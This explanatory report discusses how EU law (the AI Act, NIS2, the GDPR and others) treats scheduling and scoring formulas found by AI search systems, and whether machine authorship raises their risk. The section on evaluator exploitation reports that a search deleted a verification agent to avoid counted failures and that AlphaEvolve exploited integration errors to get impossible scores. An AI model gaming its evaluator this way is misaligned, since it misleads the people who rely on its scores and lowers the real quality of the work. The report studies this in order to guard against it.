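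Now suppose the search adds a term that divides each score by the share of offered shifts the worker has accepted. If two workers both scored −3 under the original formula, but one has accepted 90% of offers and the other 50%, they now score about −3.3 and −6, and the first gets the shift. The formula now scores workers partly on their behaviour. *Employment*, a European Commission web page of examples, classifies as high-risk a shift scheduler that uses acceptance rates, punctuality and customer ratings. The warehouse would have to notice that the search had added this term, which is easy in a short formula but harder in a rule with dozens of lines.

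By contrast, the same page classifies software that employment agencies use to rank job candidates as high-risk. A staffing agency that used even the original formula to choose temporary workers might therefore be covered, although the software in the Commission's example also considers people's skills and work history.

If the electricity network uses its formula to forecast demand and run more cheaply, the Commission would leave the formula outside the high-risk tier, provided that other systems handle safety. The formula would probably be high-risk if it decided which districts to disconnect when a shortage threatens to damage equipment, because it would then protect the grid directly. That classification also depends on the national government having identified the network operator as critical.

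The Commission's examples for electricity are hard to reconcile. It classifies a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if the system supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. But it excludes an anomaly detector whose findings go to a human operator "to enrich the decision-making process". A person could make the decision in both examples, and the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. It also excludes a forecasting system whose errors could affect grid stability, because the link to any harm is not direct enough. A formula that only recommends which districts to disconnect could be classified either way.

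The human oversight duty would also need interpretation, because a person can review a refused loan before the lender sends the letter but may have no time to approve an emergency disconnection. Oversight of the grid formula would have to mean setting limits in advance, monitoring the results and being able to switch the formula off.

This table shows what the AI Act would require in each case:

| Use of the formula | If a search found it | If a person devised it |
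|---|---|---|
| Placing jobs in a data centre | AI literacy measures only | Nothing |
| Scoring people who apply for loans | Testing, records and human oversight | Nothing |
| Assigning shifts by availability | Probably AI literacy measures only | Nothing |
| Assigning shifts by past behaviour | Testing, records and human oversight | Nothing |
| Forecasting electricity demand | AI literacy measures only | Nothing |
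| Disconnecting districts to protect the grid | Testing, records and human oversight, if the operator is a critical entity | Nothing |

### Laws that apply whoever wrote the code

The right-hand column covers only the AI Act. Several other EU laws regulate software whether a person or a search system wrote it.

For a data centre, the most important law is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that covers cloud and data-centre providers. Providers must manage risks to their systems, including risks from developing and maintaining software. The detailed rules for cloud providers also require procedures for controlling changes. Providers must report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For a cloud provider, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as significant.

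Suppose a job that requested no CPU made the Borg rule divide by zero, and the failure took a cloud service down for an hour. Google would have to report the outage under NIS2 whether AI or an engineer had written the rule. The AI Act also has a duty to report "serious incidents" to the authorities, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but that duty applies to high-risk systems. NIS2 therefore does more than the AI Act to require review of a scheduling rule. But it covers security and continuity, so a rule that merely wasted 2% of Google's machines would not breach it.

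The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. It would not normally apply to Borg, which Google runs for itself. A company that sold an installable scheduler containing the formula would have to assess its security risks, document it and fix vulnerabilities for as long as it supported the product. The division by zero might count as a vulnerability, because an attacker might be able to stop the scheduler by submitting a job with no CPU request. Since 11 September 2026, companies have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

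The new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to their property or loss of personal files without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They cannot claim for a slow website or a purely financial loss, so the Borg rule is unlikely to lead to many claims. If a supplier sold the grid formula to the electricity network and a defect in it destroyed household appliances, the owners of the appliances might have a claim.

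In such a claim, a judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the search record. The judge can also presume that the product was defective if its technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. In many countries, the manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but this would be hard to show for a division by zero in a seven-line function.

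The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the most important of these laws for the lender. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling would apply equally to a score from AlphaEvolve's formula, an analyst's formula or a neural network.

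The warehouse's scheduler could also come under Article 22 of the GDPR if it substantially reduced a worker's pay and no person had a real say in the decision. The Borg rule falls outside Article 22 because it makes no decisions about people. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR and NIS2, but White & Case reports that these were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments took effect.

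In 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The lender in the example could meet this duty fairly easily by telling a refused applicant how much of the score came from their debts, how much from missed payments, and what change would have brought the score below 0.5.

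## Whether machine authorship changes the risk of a fixed program

Laws such as NIS2 and the GDPR apply to software whether a person or a search system wrote it, while some definitions of AI depend on how a program was produced. Which approach makes more sense depends partly on whether a fixed program is riskier because a machine wrote it.

### The case for ignoring authorship

A short deterministic program, such as the Borg rule, does the same thing whoever wrote it. Engineers can read the Borg rule's seven lines, test them on recorded workloads, try them in a few cells and restore the old rule if something goes wrong. On this view, the rules for ordinary software are enough.

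Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Barbarians at the Gate*. They collected 11 case studies of AI-driven search on computer systems, most of them using OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. They argue that solutions to such problems are unusually easy to check. Anyone can confirm that a load balancer has assigned every task, and the search usually changes only a small part of the code. They report that they could easily understand all the programs it produced.

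Authorship cannot change what a given piece of code does. But reviewers rarely know everything the code will do in a live system, so they rely on tests, the author's explanation and experience with similar code. Machine authorship could make any of these less reliable, because a search can exploit mistakes in its evaluator, people may be unable to explain the result, programs may arrive faster than people can review them, and workloads may change after deployment.

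### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues first asked AlphaEvolve to find a mathematical function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had already proved that the overlap score could not exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points and can be badly wrong if the function is very irregular. AlphaEvolve always ended up exploiting this weakness with irregular functions that got impossibly high scores. If they tried the problem again, Georgiev and colleagues would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, because a computer can calculate their overlap exactly.

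The cheating was easy to notice here because the scores were impossible. A mistake in a data-centre simulator might add only half a percentage point to a rule's apparent gain, which nobody would find suspicious.

Cheng and colleagues found a case in systems research when they evolved a program of about 400 lines that coordinates several language-model agents as they write software. The evaluator counted the agents' failures, including failures to verify their work properly, and scored each program as 1/(1 + number of failures). Reducing the failures from four to two would therefore raise the score from 0.2 to 0.33. When the researchers let the search change the number and types of agents, it removed the agent that did the verification, which left no verification failures to count.

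On a separate benchmark of programming tasks, the original program succeeded on 40% of the tasks, a version to which the search had added new verification steps succeeded on 53%, and the version without the verification agent succeeded on only 30%. The program called language models, so it was not a fixed rule, but the search exploited the score by changing ordinary code.

Programs that exploit the evaluator are probably a small share of all failures. Cheng and colleagues had a language model judge 420 traces from searches like these. About a third of the failures were programs that would not run or used too many resources, and roughly half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth or so were programs that ran but had a flawed algorithm, and exploiting the evaluator is only one such flaw. However, programs that exploit the evaluator are more likely to reach production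 than programs that crash, which are unlikely to get that far, because they receive excellent scores.

Engineers also tune code to flawed benchmarks, so the risk is not unique to machines. But an engineer asked to reduce verification failures would probably realise that deleting the verification defeats the purpose, whereas a search is guided only by the score and the instructions in its prompt.

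The harm a search can do also depends on which code it is allowed to change. AlphaEvolve could not have removed Borg's check that a machine has room for a job, because that check is outside the function it was rewriting. But it could still have exploited anything the simulator left out. For example, if a simulator counted stranded resources but not evictions, a rule could cause many more evictions without lowering its score. This risk distinguishes evolved code from hand-written code, and reading the program is a poor way to address it because the mistake is in the evaluator.

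### Code that nobody can explain

Nobody can ask the author of a discovered program why a line is there. How much this matters varies by program and is hard to predict from length. FunSearch's OR-Library rule has 25 lines, and Herrmann and Pallez worked out what it does by reading them. They also found that ten of the lines could be deleted without changing where any item goes. The Weibull rule is much shorter, but they had to study it by experiment.

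Herrmann and Pallez distinguish code that people can read from code they can interpret. They adopt an earlier definition under which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They conclude that the Weibull rule was no better than a black box by that standard. The Borg rule meets the standard for individual decisions, but not for its effect on a whole fleet.

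Many discovered programs are somewhere in between. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, which searches for rules that control caches and network traffic. One of its caching rules, about 20 lines long, scores each stored object and removes the one with the lowest score. Most of the lines have a clear purpose. Objects lose points if they are large or have gone unused for a long time, and gain points for frequent use. But the rule also divides an object's age by 300 and its size by 500, and the code contains no explanation for either number.

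AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code. For most of their mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues used it to write programs that searched for a solution, and they found these programs hard to interpret. This mattered little because they could check the solutions directly. A scheduler keeps making decisions and never produces a final answer to check, so engineers need some way to judge the program itself.

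One option is to simplify the program before using it. *Using LLMs To Construct Adversarial Instances in Combinatorial Optimization* (Nikoleit, 2025) used FunSearch to write programs that generate difficult inputs for well-known algorithms. People then removed or tidied parts of the code, checking after each change that the score had not dropped noticeably. In one case, they reduced a list of 14 odd-looking item sizes to a pattern with two numbers, which led to a mathematical proof.

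Nikoleit could not always simplify the programs, some of which produced what looked like random numbers. In another case, a search found a program with a score of about 646, and editing it by hand raised the score to more than 74 million. The edited code was only a few lines long, but its structure was still too messy to support a proof. An earlier program with a score of about 5.8 was much more useful, because people could turn it into something they understood. A company that always deploys the highest-scoring program may be giving up one that its engineers could explain.

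People can also ask for readable code from the start. On one geometric problem, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to look for concise, human-readable algorithms that worked for inputs of any size. The first results were worse than a known human construction on large inputs. AlphaEvolve did better after the researchers suggested that construction as a starting point. However, the new programs were less efficient for input sizes just above powers of two. The researchers saw this in a graph, looked at the shapes the program produced and asked for a version that avoided the problem.

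Human-written code can also be hard to explain. The engineer who wrote it may have left, or may have chosen a number because it worked. Herrmann and Pallez cite a scheduling formula published in 2017, years before FunSearch, that multiplies the logarithm of a task's size by 870. They consider it, like the Weibull rule, readable but not easy to interpret.

When nobody knows why a line is there, a reviewer can delete it and run the evaluator again. If the score falls by 2%, the line helps, at least on the test data. This test is weaker than an engineer's explanation because it does not show when the line might stop helping, and it is only as reliable as the evaluator. The lack of a human author is therefore a modest problem for short programs like the Borg rule, but it is a good reason to demand more testing of long programs that nobody can simplify, or to reject them.

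### Review capacity

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company's own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

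Neither the share of changes that developers later reverted nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the additional ones tended to be larger. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved code without comment.

These results suggest that AI-written code need not quickly overwhelm a company with faults, but they offer limited reassurance. If the share of reverted changes stays the same while the number of changes doubles, so does the number of reverted changes. Developers also revert only the faults they notice. An error that crashes a website gets attention within minutes, but a scheduling rule that wastes 1% of a fleet might run unnoticed for years.

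The study has other limits as evidence about infrastructure. It covers one company, which sells software for customer support, and developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily. Output increased most in repositories created since 2022 and barely increased in older ones, which a system like Borg resembles much more closely. Most of the code also came from developers using AI tools to build features and fix bugs, whereas a search like AlphaEvolve's selects code for its score.

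Other data suggest larger drawbacks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a software analytics company, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and the number of bugs rose by 9%. If the figures for bugs and pull requests use the same baseline, bugs per pull request fell by almost half, even though the average pull request was more than twice as large. The company still has more bugs to deal with overall.

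Using AI to review code may help, but a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), did not support the idea that it eliminates the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code. In the survey, 79% of respondents had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Reviewers also have to check the AI's comments, and 89% said they did so.

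The number of discovered programs to review is not yet much of a problem. AlphaEvolve may test thousands of candidates, but engineers need to review only the few they might deploy, and public sources clearly describe only two fixed rules as running live. This could change if companies adopted Dwivedula and colleagues' proposal to generate a separate rule for each workload. Their eight caching rules cost about $7 in model fees. At that price, generating rules for 100 workloads would cost less than $100, far less than reviewing each one carefully. But if the same evaluator scored all 100 rules, engineers could examine the evaluator once in depth and spend less time on each rule.

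### Workloads that change

A fixed rule can become less suitable as the jobs or the hardware change, whether a person or a machine wrote it. For example, a rule for ordering requests to a spinning hard disk usually needs replacing when the operator switches to solid-state drives. Dwivedula and colleagues start from the premise that hand-made heuristics are brittle, and note that complex systems such as the Linux kernel often keep poor ones for years because replacing them takes so much expert work.

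Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge the same weakness in their own packing rule, which relies on two numbers chosen for a particular mix of items. The difference is that people understand the rule well enough to see how it could fail. If every item were smaller than *b*, the larger of the two numbers, the rule would close bins that still had useful space. With a bin capacity of *c*, it could use up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary. For *c* = 150 and *b* = 24, that is up to about 19% more bins.

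Discovered rules may be more vulnerable to unfamiliar data because a search can fit them so closely to its test data. Re-tests of FunSearch's packing rules found severe losses on such data. PolicySmith's results were more mixed. Each of its eight caching rules matched or beat all 14 standard methods on the one recorded workload used to find it. On other workloads from the same collection, one rule beat every standard method 48% of the time, and another did so only 14% of the time. In both collections, the best average result came from GDSF, a human-designed method published in 1998. Dwivedula and colleagues were not trying to find rules that work everywhere, but an operator whose workload is likely to change might reasonably prefer the older method.

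Fixed code can also respond to changing conditions. In one of their case studies, Cheng and colleagues looked for a rule for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, while still meeting each job's deadline. The best human-designed rule compared a job's progress with a steady schedule. The discovered rule also tracked how often cheap machines had recently been available, and became more cautious when the supply was unstable. It met every deadline and saved 7% more on average. However, it can respond only to the conditions it measures.

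A search can also produce a replacement quickly. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest monitoring a system for changes in its workload and starting a new search when one occurs, while the old rule keeps running. Over time, an operator could build a library of rules for different conditions. But each replacement would need its own review, and a search that used old data would produce another outdated rule.

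Changing workloads are a reason to monitor any fixed heuristic. Machine authorship adds to the concern mainly when a search used a narrow set of test data. An operator could leave a few cells on the old rule and check regularly whether the new one is still better.

### What automatic checks can add

PolicySmith also shows how much a machine can check about code regardless of who wrote it. In a second experiment, Dwivedula and colleagues used it to write rules for congestion control, which decides how much data a computer sends before waiting for confirmation that it has arrived. These rules run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

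Linux can run small programs inside the kernel through eBPF. A verifier first analyses each program and rejects it if it might do something unsafe. Of 100 rules that PolicySmith generated, 63 passed the first time, and another 19 passed after the language model received the error messages. The most common faults were forbidden arithmetic with decimal fractions and missing checks for division by zero. A similar verifier would probably have flagged the Borg formula, which has no check for division by zero in its published form.

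The verifier had established that the rules that passed were safe to run in the kernel, but their performance varied widely. On a simulated network link, some used 98% of the available capacity and others only 23%, and the average delay ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds.

Automatic checks are therefore useful for requirements that people can state exactly. For the Borg rule, one such requirement would be that every valid job gets a finite score on every machine with room for it. A tool might be able to prove this for a seven-line function, and the proof would be just as valuable if an engineer had written the function.

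### Reviewing the evaluator

Exploitation, one of the four reasons for treating machine-written programs differently, is almost entirely a problem with the evaluator. Changing workloads are partly an evaluator problem, because the evaluator's data goes out of date. When nobody can explain a line, the case for keeping it depends on the evaluator, and when there are too many programs to review individually, a trustworthy evaluator matters more. Only the difficulty of reading long or obscure code is mainly a problem with the program itself.

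For a reviewer, whether a program was chosen for its score probably matters more than whether a machine wrote it. An engineer who tries 500 versions of a formula and keeps the best one creates much the same risk as a search system. Machine authorship is still a useful warning sign, because a search system makes this kind of selection quick and easy.

A review could start with what the score rewards. In one of Cheng and colleagues' case studies, the search looked for a program that reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. Half of the score was the proportion of work reused, and the other half was 1/(1 + t), where t is the program's running time in seconds. Suppose one program allows 60% reuse and takes 1 second, while another allows 50% and takes a quarter of a second. The first scores 0.55 and the second 0.65, even though the lost reuse could easily outweigh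 the time saved. The final program in the study kept a similar level of reuse, but an earlier version had sacrificed some of it for speed. A reviewer should also ask what the score omits.

Before using the simulator to judge new rules, engineers can run the existing rule in both the simulator and the real system and check whether the results agree. Cheng and colleagues recommend refining a simulator until its measurements match those of the real system. Some simulators are short enough to read in full. The one they used to test how to spread a language model's work across processors had 168 lines. Their simulator for database transactions assumed that every operation takes the same amount of time, an assumption a reviewer could quickly notice and then test. Google's data-centre simulator is probably far larger, so reviewing it would take more work than reading the Borg formula.

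Measuring the same thing a second way can expose errors in the first measurement. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of triangles that cover as little area as possible, they calculated the area with a geometry library and also estimated it by sampling points. A program that exploited a flaw in one method would be unlikely to get the same wrong result from the other. Such checks matter even when the results look good. In Nikoleit's work, the scoring code for one problem undercounted some solutions, and nobody noticed until a whole search had finished. The mistake happened not to affect the best program's score.

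The test data needs its own review. Cheng and colleagues found that rules for cheap cloud machines did worse on new workloads when the search had used only a small part of the available data. They recommend varied workloads that include rare cases, along with tests designed to make a program fail.

A search system can help find such tests. Nikoleit used FunSearch to look for lists of items that the best-fit rule packs badly when they arrive in random order. Suppose each bin holds 42 units, and there are six items of size 7 and seven of size 6. Two bins are enough if each holds items of only one size. In a random order, best fit usually mixes the sizes and needs a third bin. Larger versions of this example led to a proof that, for the worst lists, best fit uses 1.5 times as many bins as necessary on average across random orders. Engineers could run the same kind of search against a new scheduling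 rule before deploying it, looking for combinations of jobs that leave the most resources stranded.

They could also test the evaluator with programs they know to be bad, such as the Borg rule with its minus sign removed or a rule that causes constant evictions. Both should score terribly, and if either scores well, the evaluator needs fixing before anyone relies on it to judge a proposed improvement.

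Thorough tests may be too slow to run on thousands of candidates. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with a quick, rough estimate, moving to more detailed simulators and ending on the real system. Only candidates that pass one stage go on to the next, so only a few programs need the most realistic tests. If engineers later find a mistake in the evaluator, they should rescore the deployed program and its closest alternatives, because a different one might score best once the mistake is corrected.
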